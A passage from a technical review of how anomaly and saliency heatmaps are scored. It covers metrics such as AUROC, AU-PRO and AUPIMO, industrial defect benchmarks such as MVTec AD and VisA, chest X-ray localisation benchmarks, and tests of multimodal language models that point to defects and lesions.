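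The pixel AUROC of this map is at least 0.99, even if all 9,990 false pixels are hotter than the defect, because they make up only 1% of the normal pixels. In that worst case the hit rate is zero, and a worker who checked the hottest area would find sound material.

*Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022), a survey, gives the same explanation for high AUROC values on maps that visibly include too much background. *MIAD* (2022) objects that AUROC gives equal weight to performance at low and high false-positive rates, whereas factories need good performance at low rates because people have to check the alarms.

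Average precision takes the precision at each level of recall and averages it. Normal pixels that nobody would confuse with a defect no longer improve the score. For the map just described, average precision is about 5% in the worst case. *Towards Accurate Unified Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) adopts it for this reason, together with the Dice coefficient, which for pixels is the same as F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

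Best F1 is the highest F1 at any threshold. F1 rises whenever IoU does, since F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). Best F1 and best IoU therefore rank maps in the same order on the same set of pixels, so reporting both adds no independent evidence.

Precision depends on how much of the image is defective. If the defect in the example covered 10,000 pixels instead of 1,000, the same true-positive and false-positive rates would give a precision of 50% instead of 9%. Average precision may therefore be higher on one product than on another only because the first product's defects are larger.

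In *AUPIMO*, Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues (2024) also object that average precision depends on which defects happen to be in the test set. It includes thresholds so high that only the easiest defects are detected, and others so low that the hardest defect determines them. Best F1 has a related problem because it uses the test annotations to choose the threshold, while a factory has to set its threshold before the next defect arrives.

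In *Benchmarking Framework for Anomaly Localization*, Gangopadhyay, Hong and colleagues set aside 30% of the test images, including some defective ones, to choose the threshold. They compared several rules for choosing it, one of which maximises the geometric mean of the true-positive rate and one minus the false-positive rate. In the million-pixel example, the threshold with 9% precision scores 0.995 under this rule. A higher threshold that marked 900 of the 1,000 defect pixels and only 100 normal ones would have 90% precision but score 0.949, so the lower threshold would be chosen. Maximising F1 would instead select the higher threshold, which scores 0.90 compared with 0.17 for the lower one.

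Cropping can also improve a score without improving the map. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) criticises testing only the centre of each photograph, which reduces false positives and can hide defects near the edge. Cropping a 256-pixel image to 224 pixels, as in the original PatchCore experiments, removes 23% of its area. Bertoldo and colleagues recommend leaving images uncropped and computing scores at the full resolution of the annotations.

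### Equal weight for each defect

Pixel measures give more weight to large defects. Suppose an image contains one defect of 9,900 pixels and another of 100, and a map marks all of the large one and none of the small one. Its pixel recall is 99%, although it misses half of the defects, and the one it misses might be the crack that makes the part fail.

Per-region overlap (PRO) avoids this by computing recall separately for each connected region of the annotation and averaging the results. *The MVTec 3D-AD Dataset for Unsupervised 3D Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021) gives the formula for K regions C₁ to C_K, where P is the set of marked pixels:

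PRO = (1/K) × Σₖ |P ∩ Cₖ| ÷ |Cₖ|

For the two defects, this is (1 + 0) ÷ 2, or 50%. A map that covered half of each defect would also score 50%, but it would be much more useful to an inspector because it points to both. Instance average precision, a variant that Bertoldo and colleagues describe, counts a region as found once the map marks at least half of its pixels.

PRO contains no penalty for false positives, and a program that marked the whole image would score 100%. Benchmarks therefore plot PRO against the pixel false-positive rate f as the threshold falls. AU-PRO is the area under this curve up to a limit U, divided by U so that the maximum is 1:

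AU-PRO = (1/U) × ∫ PRO(f) df, from f = 0 to f = U

The usual limit is 30%. According to Bertoldo and colleagues, it was meant to mark the worst acceptable case, because the outlines of defects stop being meaningful at about that point. It is still very generous, since in a million-pixel image 30% is roughly 300,000 normal pixels. *EfficientAD* (2023), which presents a fast anomaly detector, reports results at both 30% and 5%.

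The limit on the false-positive rate has a large effect on AU-PRO. The earlier map, with a 1,000-pixel defect and 9,990 hotter false pixels, detects none of the defect until the false-positive rate reaches 1%, and then detects all of it. Its AU-PRO is 0.97 with a limit of 30%, 0.80 with a limit of 5%, and zero with a limit of 1%. With no limit it would be 0.99. Bertoldo and colleagues found that the AU-PRO reported for PyramidFlow, a published method, was higher than theirs because its code had left out the limit.

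AU-PRO weights each region equally, so it is also vulnerable to untidy annotations. Bertoldo and colleagues found masks in VisA, another industrial benchmark, with meaningless specks around the real defect, some only one pixel. If a mask contains one real defect and three specks, a map that covers the defect perfectly but misses the specks has a PRO of 25%. If an annotator draws a scratch in ten separate pieces, it counts ten times as much as a scratch drawn in a single stroke.

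Some benchmarks combine measures. Zhang and colleagues report an average of seven scores. Four evaluate the map: pixel AUROC, pixel average precision, best pixel F1 and AU-PRO. The other three evaluate only the score for the whole image, so a method can raise the average by ranking images better even if its maps stay the same.

### Counting false alarms on normal images only

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading methods often differ in AU-PRO by less than one percentage point on older industrial benchmarks. A method can score highly and still make serious mistakes. Bertoldo and colleagues show two photographs of pills with maps from the best method for that product. The method had a pixel AUROC of 98.7% and an AU-PRO of 96.7%, but its map of the defect-free pill was hotter than its map of the defective one.

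Their alternative, AUPIMO (area under the per-image overlap curve), sets a much lower limit on false positives and counts them only on images of sound parts. For a threshold t, let F(t) be the average share of pixels marked on the normal images. Let R(t) be the recall within one defective image, meaning the share of its defect pixels that the map marks. That image's score is

AUPIMO = [1 ÷ ln(U/L)] × ∫ R d(ln F), from F = L to F = U

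The default limits are L = 0.00001 and U = 0.0001, so in images of a million pixels the score averages recall over thresholds that mark between 10 and 100 pixels on a typical defect-free part. The logarithm gives equal weight to each doubling of the false-positive rate, so the step from 10 to 20 pixels counts as much as the step from 50 to 100.

The map in the earlier example would score zero if normal images had the same kind of hot false patch. The permitted thresholds would be so high that they would mark at most 100 of the 9,990 false pixels and none of the cooler defect.

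Using only normal images has two advantages. First, the permitted thresholds don't depend on the particular defects in the dataset. This matters because an anomaly detector is supposed to find defects nobody has seen yet. Second, normal images have no outlines, so an imprecise outline cannot turn correctly marked pixels into false positives, though it can still distort recall.

Each defective image gets its own score, instead of one score for the whole test set. An engineer can look up the images on which a method fails and tell whether an average of 70% means the method finds most of every defect or completely misses three defects in ten.

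However, AUPIMO does not give small defects equal weight within an image. For the image with defects of 9,900 and 100 pixels, a map that marked only the large defect at every permitted threshold would score 99%. The average false-positive rate also does not show how false alarms are spread across images. With 100 normal images of a million pixels each, the upper limit allows 10,000 false pixels in total, and all of them could be in one image.

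A more basic weakness is that AUPIMO does not penalise false positives on defective images. A map that turned completely red whenever a part had a defect and stayed blue otherwise would score 100%. It would detect defects perfectly but give the inspector no idea where to look. Bertoldo and colleagues acknowledge that AUPIMO measures recall and not the quality of the outline, so a measure such as IoU is needed to assess the outline.

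### Ways to score well without helping

Each measure answers a narrow question, and a map can do well on it while being of little use to an inspector or radiologist.

| Measure | Question it answers | How an unhelpful map can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Is the hottest point inside the annotation? | It peaks at the same central spot in every image, and the annotations are large |
| Relevance mass accuracy | How much of the map's total is inside? | It has one hot pixel in a large lesion and zeros elsewhere |
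| IoU with a cutoff of 0.1 | Do the two regions overlap at least a little? | Its box is nine times the size of the lesion |
| Intersection over the predicted box | How much of the predicted box is inside the annotation? | Its box is a tiny part of a large lesion |
| Pixel AUROC | Do defect pixels usually outrank normal ones? | It marks a false area ten times the size of the defect |
| Average precision or best F1 | Are the marked pixels mostly defective, and do they include most of the defect pixels? | It finds large defects and misses small ones |
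| AU-PRO, 30% limit | How much of each defect does the map cover, on average? | It covers every defect but also several per cent of the sound surface |
| AUPIMO | How much of the defect is visible when sound parts are almost free of marks? | It turns the whole image red whenever there is a defect |

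## Benchmarks for industrial defects

Most benchmarks for factory defects follow the same protocol, which *SubspaceAD* (2026) describes for the two best-known collections. Researchers fit a detector only to photographs of defect-free parts. They then run it on a test set of defect-free and defective parts and compare its anomaly maps with pixel masks of the defects. Training only on defect-free parts is practical because a manufacturer can hardly list every way a part might fail before production starts, but can easily collect photographs of defect-free ones (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, *From Benchmarks to Reality*, 2025).

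### MVTec AD and VisA

MVTec released MVTec AD in 2019. Its 5,354 photographs cover 15 categories: ten objects, such as bottles, cables and screws, and five textures, such as leather and wood. *Multi-AD* (2026) counts 73 types of defect in the dataset, from scratches to missing parts. VisA, from 2022, has 10,821 photographs in 12 categories, including macaroni, cashews and chewing gum.

MVTec AD and VisA are nearly solved by the usual measures. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained a reconstruction method from 2025, which reached an image AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD and 98.9% on VisA, with an AU-PRO of about 95% on each. Although they used the original developers' code, their AU-PRO on VisA was 0.87 points above the published figure. Differences of less than a point between leading methods, like those Heckler-Kram and colleagues report, are therefore weak evidence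 that one method is better.

High averages can also hide poor maps. Zhang (2025) reported a pixel AUROC of 96.8% for the SimpleNet method on MVTec AD, but a best IoU of only 36.4%. Small defects are a particular weakness. Liang and Osorio Rivera set an alarm threshold two standard deviations above the mean score of the defect-free test images, and only 63.6% of the 250 MVTec AD images with the smallest defects exceeded it. They pooled all 15 categories, so differences between products may account for some of the misses.

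Bertoldo and colleagues rescored eight methods on all 27 categories of the two collections using AUPIMO, which measures how much of a defect a map marks when it is set to leave defect-free items almost unmarked. On MVTec AD's zippers, the two best methods were 0.1 points apart in pixel AUROC and 0.4 in AU-PRO, but AUPIMO separated them clearly. Several methods scored 100% on some zipper images and 0% on others, so an inspector using one of them would see the whole defect on some zippers and none of it on others.

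No method did reasonably well on every category. PatchCore was strong on many products but poor on one of VisA's macaroni sets, which EfficientAD handled reasonably well. Bertoldo and colleagues concluded that neither collection is close to solved and that a factory should choose a method for each product. They shrank every photograph to 256 × 256 pixels, which may explain some of the failures. When Liang and Osorio Rivera enlarged their input images from 224 × 224 to 448 × 448 pixels, AU-PRO on MVTec AD rose by 2.9 points.

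### MVTec AD 2

In 2025 MVTec released a harder collection, MVTec AD 2, with more than 8,000 high-resolution photographs of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Vials and jelly are transparent, and cans and sheet metal reflect the lamps. Rice, walnuts and wall plugs lie in overlapping heaps, so no two defect-free images look alike. Some defects are extremely small, and others lie at the edge of the photograph.

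The collection also tests whether a detector copes with changed lighting. MVTec photographed each product under four to six lighting conditions, but the training images include only the regular one. There are three test sets. The public set covers every lighting condition and comes with masks. The private set has regular lighting only, and the private-mixed set shows the same scenes under varied lighting. MVTec withholds the masks for both private sets, so researchers must upload their maps to a server for scoring. In the 2025 VAND 3.0 challenge, each account could submit only twice a week, which limited tuning by trial and error.

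The challenge ranked entries by pixel F1 at a threshold that entrants had to choose in advance, a stricter test than best F1. The table gives F1 for four of the original baselines, the 2025 winner (ISVL) and a 2026 entry described in *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | F1, regular lighting | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
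| RD++ | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| ISVL (2025) | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The best scores have more than doubled since the dataset's release, and the newer methods' scores drop much less when the lighting changes. The best scores are still far below those on MVTec AD. For a single product, an F1 of 57% corresponds to an IoU of about 40%.

SuperADD builds on PatchCore but uses a much larger pretrained network. It examines each photograph in overlapping tiles and varies the brightness of the training images by up to 20%. To set its threshold, the program holds back an eighth of the defect-free training images, finds the 95th percentile of their anomaly values, and multiplies it by a constant. Roming and colleagues found that constants of 1.3 to 1.5 worked well. The program then closes small gaps in the marked areas and fills holes. The 2026 rules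 required the same settings for all eight products, whereas some 2025 entrants had used a different kind of network for each.

F1 depends heavily on the threshold. PatchCore's F1 in the table is about a quarter of EfficientAD's. But in baseline results that Liang and Osorio Rivera reproduce, the two methods' AU-PRO scores on the private set, at a 5% false-positive limit, were within about two points of each other at both image sizes tested. PatchCore's maps apparently ranked the pixels about as well as EfficientAD's, so a badly placed threshold probably explains much of its low F1. In the same results, higher resolution raised PatchCore's AU-PRO from 28.8% with 256-pixel images to 41.9% with 512-pixel images.

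SuperADD's results varied widely around their average. On the private set, its F1 was 88.5% for fabric but 11.6% for cans, and the score for cans fell to 0.4% under mixed lighting. For wall plugs, its F1 was 79.2% on the public images but 26.4% on the private ones, a drop that Roming and colleagues attribute mainly to subtler defects in the private set.

Settings chosen on older datasets may not transfer to MVTec AD 2 either. INP-Former, which Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained, summarises the normal patterns in each image as a few prototypes, six by default. With six, its image AUROC on the public test set was 63.4%, and close to chance for cans and wall plugs. A single prototype gave a higher AU-PRO than six on all three test sets, although it had been the worst setting on MVTec AD and VisA.

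*Real-IAD Variety* (2026) contains 198,950 images of 160 kinds of object from 28 industries. Another recent collection, *Robust AD*, tests detectors on real changes in lighting, pose and background between training and use, because simulated changes are often simpler than real ones.

### Logical defects

Roming and colleagues report that SuperADD often fails to detect that a piece has broken off a wall plug or that a vial is empty. Missing parts and contents are hard to annotate as well as to detect. A structural defect, such as a scratch or dent, occupies specific pixels, whereas a logical defect breaks a rule about what the image should contain, such as when a part is missing, in the wrong place or wrongly combined with another. Heckler-Kram and colleagues give the example of a bottle of orange juice with a cherry juice label. The juice and the label are both flawless, so either could count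 as the mistake.

MVTec LOCO contains both kinds of defect. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), a survey, counts 3,644 images in five categories. For logical defects, the masks cover every pixel that could reasonably count as the defect, and each mask has a saturation area, the number of pixels a map must mark to earn full credit. The resulting measure is called saturated per-region overlap (sPRO). For K regions Cₖ with saturation areas sₖ, and a set P of marked pixels,

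sPRO = (1/K) × Σₖ min( |P ∩ Cₖ| ÷ sₖ, 1 )

Suppose each compartment of a box should hold one pin, and one compartment is empty. The mask covers the whole compartment, say 10,000 pixels, and the saturation area is the size of a pin, say 1,500 pixels. A map that marks any 1,500 pixels in the compartment scores 100%. The same map would score only 15% under ordinary PRO, even though nobody can say exactly where in the compartment the missing pin should be.

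This makes the scoring fairer, but a correctly placed highlight may still puzzle the viewer. An inspector who sees an undamaged cherry label highlighted in red has to work out that the label belongs on another drink, and could easily dismiss the highlight as a false alarm. Heckler-Kram and colleagues conclude that logical defects need some explanation beyond an anomaly map.

A 2025 challenge had a separate track for MVTec LOCO that scored only whether each image was correctly classified as normal or defective. Entrants could use between one and eight normal images per category. The winner's best F1 was 93.6%, compared with 77.3% for random scores. Random scores do this well because most of the images are defective. Flagging every image gives a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of defective images, so an F1 of 77.3% corresponds to a share of about 63%.

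### Language models that judge and locate defects

Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, could in principle say which rule a defect breaks. *M3-AD* (2026) tests whether they can judge an industrial image and locate the defect. It re-annotates images from public collections, including MVTec AD and VisA, and reports results for textures, workpieces and electronic components. The localisation score is an F1 that counts a predicted location as correct if its IoU is at least 0.3.

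| Model | Accuracy of the verdict | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 65.7% | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.0% | 0.201 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 66.6% | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 79.9% | 0.164 |
| RA-Monitor, 4 billion parameters | 80.3% | 0.653 |

A model's verdicts can be much better than its localisation. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 13 points in accuracy but located defects less well. On workpieces, its verdict was right in 73.7% of cases, but its localisation score was 0.016. An inspector who followed its marks would nearly always look in the wrong place.

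M3-AD introduces RA-Monitor, a small Qwen model trained further, partly to reconsider doubtful first answers. Most of its gain in localisation came from training on worked answers without any reconsideration, which raised the score to 0.597. The other models may therefore have scored low more because they lacked practice at this task than because they could not see the defect. The comparison also favours RA-Monitor because its training images and the test images came from the same pool. The commercial models were small versions from 2025, so the results do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

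Another approach is to use the language model's verdict to guide an anomaly map. In *MOPDA* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the model first classifies the part as defective or not. A second pass uses that verdict to form one reference for "normal" and one for "abnormal", and each patch gets its value from its similarity to the two. Replacing the model's verdict with the true one improved all six measures of detection and localisation, while replacing it with a false one made all six worse. A wrong verdict can therefore degrade the map that an inspector might use to check it.

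### How a production line differs

Benchmark test sets contain a much higher share of defective items than factory output does. In MVTec AD, 1,258 of the 1,725 test images are defective, or 73%. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) lists 63 defective images out of 83 for the bottle category. At the Siemens plant in Rastatt, manual checks found about 10 faulty boards in every 1,000.

AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of defective items, but the share of alarms that are correct does. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would raise about 60 correct alarms and one false one on the bottle test set. On 1,000 boards with 10 faults, it would raise nine or ten correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so roughly five alarms in six would be false. This could cause alarm fatigue, however well the heatmap marks the real defects.

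The consequences of false alarms and missed defects also differ from one factory to another. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a false alarm may take ten seconds of a worker's time, while a missed crack may lead to a product recall. A factory would set its threshold in advance, according to those consequences. Benchmark entrants have sometimes had an easier task. According to Roming and colleagues, the original version of SuperAD, on which SuperADD builds, took its thresholds from test images with known annotations.

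Training only on defect-free images may be too strict for a factory that has already collected some rejects. *ISP-AD* (2026), which presents a large dataset from real production, found that adding a small number of real defects to the training images helped detectors achieve high recall with few false alarms.

Accuracy scores also leave out the time a method takes per part. INP-Former took 40 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor, not counting the time to prepare the image and the map. That is fast enough for a worker who spends ten seconds on each board, but too slow for a line that passes 50 parts a second. A smaller network took 14 milliseconds but scored 0.6 points lower on AU-PRO on MVTec AD. No entrant in the 2025 MVTec AD 2 track stated how long its method took or how much memory it needed. VAND's *Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection 2026 Challenge* (2026) offered about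 $6,000 for the best trade-off between efficiency and performance, twice the prize for the best performance alone.

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* adds that popular collections mostly show defects that people made on purpose in a laboratory. It reports that new methods often do much worse in production or need impractical amounts of computation.

### A heatmap tool for inspecting metal parts

Szklarzewski and colleagues, some of them engineers from Los Alamos National Laboratory, ran into these problems while building a tool for inspectors. Their dataset, BowTie, has 1,360 photographs of reflective metal parts, of which inspectors had rejected 119. The defects include gouges, surface particles and edge nicks. The team left out one tray of parts whose photographs had inconsistent colour and zoom, and sorted the rest into three groups by colour profile.

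The team trained 19 anomaly detectors on good parts only and chose each threshold on a separate set of images that included some rejects. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 for good parts and the F1 for rejects. EfficientAD scored highest on two colour profiles, with 0.872 and 0.760, and PatchCore scored highest on the third, with 0.820. On the second profile, PatchCore scored 0.500 and CFlow scored 0.170, down from CFlow's 0.863 on the first. When the team pooled all three profiles, Dinomaly scored highest, with 0.771.

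The exact rankings are somewhat uncertain because the test set for the second profile contained only ten rejects, and each one changed recall by ten percentage points. BowTie also has no pixel masks, so these scores measure verdicts on whole images. The team could inspect the heatmaps by eye but could not score their localisation.

The labels of the good parts were also in doubt. The team ran each of the 19 detectors on its own training images and listed the images that at least six detectors flagged as anomalous. They sent the list to experts for review instead of relabelling the images automatically. Users of a benchmark with carefully checked training images do not have to do this, but a factory may have to before it can trust its own "defect-free" examples.

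Before the new tool, inspectors looked at each photograph in a separate viewer and typed their findings into a spreadsheet, which kept no record of where a defect was. The tool has three components: AnnoMate for drawing and reviewing outlines, MicroSentryAI for finding suspect regions, and a program that compares masks. MicroSentryAI shows a heatmap, and a general segmentation model turns the hot areas into outlines. The inspector can accept, reject or redraw each outline and makes the final decision on the part. Trainees can compare their outlines with cases that experts have reviewed.

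The team lists the benchmark, the check of the training labels and the software as its contributions, but not a comparison of inspectors working with and without the heatmap. The case therefore shows how a factory can fit heatmaps into inspection, but not whether they improve decisions. The design could also bias later benchmarks. Finished inspections are used to retrain the detectors, and an inspector in a hurry may accept a rough outline instead of redrawing it. Future heatmaps would then score well partly because the annotations came from earlier heatmaps.

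## Benchmarks for lesions on chest radiographs

Chest X-rays became the main medical test for heatmaps largely because hospitals already stored huge numbers of them, each with a written report. Training a classifier takes tens of thousands of labelled images, and people without medical training can't label X-rays as they can everyday photographs. Wang and colleagues instead wrote software that took labels from the reports by searching for names of diseases, ignoring those the radiologist had ruled out or was unsure about. The collection has since grown into ChestX-ray14, with labels for 14 findings on 112,120 X-rays. Drawing a box around every finding by hand was not feasible, so the team trained its classifiers on the labels alone and used heatmaps to estimate the locations.

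Unlike the factory detector, which learns only from defect-free parts, a chest X-ray classifier learns from patients with and without each finding. The classifier produces a separate score and attribution map for each finding. The benchmark tests whether the map for a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, matches the region that a radiologist marked. Healthy chests also vary with age, build and posture far more than sound circuit boards do, so an unusual region on a chest X-ray is less likely to be a sign of disease than one on a circuit board is to be a defect.

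The mined labels contain errors. On 2,435 hand-annotated reports, 90% of the labels from Wang and colleagues' software were correct, but only 74% of those for infiltration (a vague term for hazy areas in the lung). That test measured agreement with the reports, and a report can mention things that the image doesn't show. Qiu cites a radiologist's review of about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and one other collection. In that review, the share of correct positive labels was mostly 10 to 30 percentage points below the documented figures. A heatmap may miss a lesion because the classifier learned from wrong labels.

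### Three collections with expert regions

Three public collections supply most of the regions against which researchers score the maps.

| | ChestX-ray14 boxes | CheXlocalize | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | NIH Clinical Center, US | Stanford Hospital, US | Two hospitals in Hanoi |
| Images | 880 | 234 for tuning, 668 for testing | 15,000 for training, 3,000 for testing |
| Findings with regions | 8 | 10 | 22 |
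| Type of region | Boxes | Pixel masks | Boxes |
| Radiologists | One for each box | Two for the reference, three others for comparison | Three for each training image, five for each test image |
| Told the finding in advance? | Yes | Yes | No |

The ChestX-ray14 boxes are the oldest and most widely used. The original paper describes 1,600 boxes on 983 images, but according to Qiu the released file has 984 boxes on 880 images. All of these images are in the official test set, so the collection has no separate boxes for tuning a method. Researchers who use the boxes to choose a threshold are therefore tuning and testing on the same boxes. The collection also has no boxes from a second reader, so it can't show how well another radiologist would have done.

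Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) filled that gap with CheXlocalize, introduced in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined nine kinds of abnormality, along with support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings on the test images and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first pair serves as the human benchmark for both IoU and hit rate.

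In *VinDr-CXR*, Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) describe a much larger effort by 17 radiologists. Three of them read each test image independently, and two more experienced colleagues then settled the disagreements. Nobody told the readers what to look for, so they had to find the abnormalities as well as outline them. In the other two collections, the radiologists already knew which finding was present. The human hit rates from CheXlocalize therefore measure how well radiologists can point to a known finding, and probably overstate how often they would notice it unprompted.

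Even a large collection can contain few examples of a particular finding. VinDr-CXR's test set has 309 enlarged hearts but only 18 collapsed lungs and two broken collarbones. CheXlocalize's test set has 10 images with a collapsed lung and 14 with a lung lesion, so one image can change the hit rate by ten percentage points for collapsed lungs and about seven for lung lesions.

### Early tests of localisation and repeatability

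The first results on the NIH boxes varied widely between findings. Wang and colleagues counted a predicted box as correct if at least 10% of it lay inside the annotation. By this lenient rule, their heatmaps located 99% of enlarged hearts but only 16% of nodules (small round spots in the lung). When they required at least half of the predicted box to lie inside, the figures fell to 88% and 1%.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) asked whether such maps were good enough to use for localisation. They tested eight attribution methods on two further public collections, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse) and one with boxes around pneumonia. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average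 precision. They compared the maps with networks trained on the outlines or boxes themselves, and with a crude fixed map, the same for all patients, made by averaging the annotations on other images.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attribution method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average map | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on expert regions | 0.404 | 0.596 |

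Only XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels, did significantly better than the fixed map, which ignores the patient's X-ray. Grad-CAM's performance on pneumothorax was not significantly different from the fixed map's.

The same team then replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that explains the trained network should become unrecognisable under this test. Grad-CAM's maps did, but XRAI's remained recognisable even after every layer had been randomised. Although XRAI located disease best, its maps depended too little on what the network had learned.

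To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained the same type of classifier twice and compared the two sets of maps with a similarity index, on which 1 means identical images and 0 means no structural similarity. On pneumothorax, XRAI scored 0.643 and the least repeatable method 0.176, compared with 0.976 for two networks trained on the outlines. A hospital that installed a retrained version of the same software could therefore see different highlights on the same X-ray. This variation doesn't prove that the maps are wrong, since two classifiers can reach similar accuracy from different evidence, but it makes them a poor guide to the lesion's position. Arun and colleagues recommended using a detector or segmenter whenever location is the goal, though these need regions marked by experts for training.

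### Seven methods against radiologists

Without a human comparison, researchers could not easily tell whether a low score came from a bad map or from a finding that nobody could outline consistently. Saporta and colleagues could at least partly separate these two causes. They trained three types of convolutional network on the labels of CheXpert, the Stanford collection from which CheXlocalize comes. They tested Grad-CAM, the related methods Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, occlusion, and three methods that trace the network's output back to individual pixels (Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation).

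To measure IoU, a program turned each map into a region by picking the threshold that best separated its bright pixels from its dark ones. Thresholds tuned on the validation images gave similar results. The main comparison included only findings that the classifier had correctly detected, so the classifier's misses did not lower the maps' scores.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination. In relative terms, its average IoU across the ten findings was still 26.6% below that of the benchmark radiologists (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its average hit rate was 29.4% below theirs (15.0% to 43.2%). For lung lesions, where the gap was widest, the radiologists' hit rate was 85.0% and Grad-CAM's was 29.0%, which is 65.9% lower.

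Good classification did not guarantee good localisation. The classifier recognised support devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but its heatmaps for them had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 35.7%. Saporta and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell from a low localisation score whether the classifier or Grad-CAM is at fault.

Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation it was 56.1% higher. This is weaker evidence for Grad-CAM than it seems, because the benchmark radiologists tended to draw smaller regions than the reference pair, so a broad, blurry map could overlap the reference better than a careful human outline. Grad-CAM's hit rate, which doesn't depend on the size of the outline, was not significantly higher than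 the radiologists' on any finding.

The gap was largest for small regions and complicated shapes. Saporta and colleagues fitted a separate straight line for each feature, with the feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. The fitted IoU rose by 0.566 from the smallest regions to the largest, fell by 0.425 from the least elongated to the most, and fell by 0.256 from the most rectangular to the least. When a finding appeared in several places, the heatmap often covered them with one large patch. The team suspects that part of the cause is the coarse grid behind the map, which has 14 × 14 cells stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. Because each line used only one feature, the analysis can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between, for example, an enlarged heart and a nodule.

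Localisation also improved with the model's confidence. The rank correlation between predicted probability and IoU was 0.285 over all ten findings and 0.690 for fluid around the lungs. The researchers took this as a sign that heatmaps may be safer to use when the model is confident. However, part of the correlation comes from the scoring method. The analysis included missed findings and false alarms, and the program blanked the predicted region whenever the probability was too low, so a low probability could force the IoU to zero however well the underlying map matched the lesion.

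Grad-CAM heatmaps still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues reported that on 520 findings from CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

### Asking a language model to point

Another way to locate a lesion is to ask a multimodal language model where it is. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) laid an 8 × 8 grid over each CheXlocalize test image, told the model which finding was present and asked for the one cell where it was most prominent. An answer counted as a hit if at least half of the chosen cell lay inside the radiologists' mask. If no cell met that condition, any overlap was enough.

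Across nine findings, excluding support devices, GPT-5 averaged 49.7%, GPT-4 39.1% and MedGemma, a smaller model trained on medical images, 17.7%. Choosing cells at random would have scored 11.9%. All three models scored below the Grad-CAM results of Saporta and colleagues (59.9%) and the radiologists (80.1%). The comparison is slightly unfair to the language models, which saw images cropped and shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels and had no special training for the task. Three solved examples raised MedGemma's score to 32.0%, but GPT-5's only to 52.1%.

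A radiologist also reviewed the wrong answers on frontal X-rays. 6.3% of GPT-5's answers were in places where the finding could not occur, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4 and 29.9% for MedGemma. In one patient, for example, both GPT models placed a collapsed lung in the shoulder. When GPT-5 was wrong, it typically chose a plausible part of the chest, which a hurried reader might accept more readily than an absurd answer.

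Newer models still have trouble with position. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of them in *CheXpercept*, a set of 2,100 chest X-rays with lesion outlines checked by medical experts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 84.3% and 90.0% accurate at judging whether a finding was present, but only 54.7% and 57.1% accurate at judging whether a drawn outline needed major correction, even after the researchers had corrected any earlier mistake. Guessing would give 50%. With an accurate outline drawn on the image, they correctly named the lung regions it covered in 58.2% and 57.2% of cases. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, did best on that question at 64.7%, while the best medical model reached only 41.0%.

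CT scans are harder still, because the model must also choose the right slice. In *ABRA* (2026), six models had to mark a new lesion on 90 follow-up scans, and none scored a hit. Even the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the correct slice in only 3.3% of the tasks.

Training models specifically to locate abnormalities appears to help, as it did for factory defects with RA-Monitor. Liu, Cao and colleagues (*RadSight*, 2026) trained the RadSight model on millions of examples that included lesion positions and attributes before teaching it to diagnose. They report particularly large gains over existing models in matching findings to regions.

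The newest commercial models have been tested on whether they still report a lesion after it has been erased, which doesn't require them to point to it. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) digitally replaced lesions with plausible tissue in chest X-rays and several other kinds of medical image. Nine models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, recognised the finding in 82.9% to 88.8% of the original images and still reported it in 41.1% to 61.6% of the images after it had been erased. Some erasures left traces, but on the 20 that specialists accepted as complete, the models reported the finding 43.3% of the time. A correct "yes" from such a model is therefore poor evidence that it has located the lesion.

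### Easy and difficult findings

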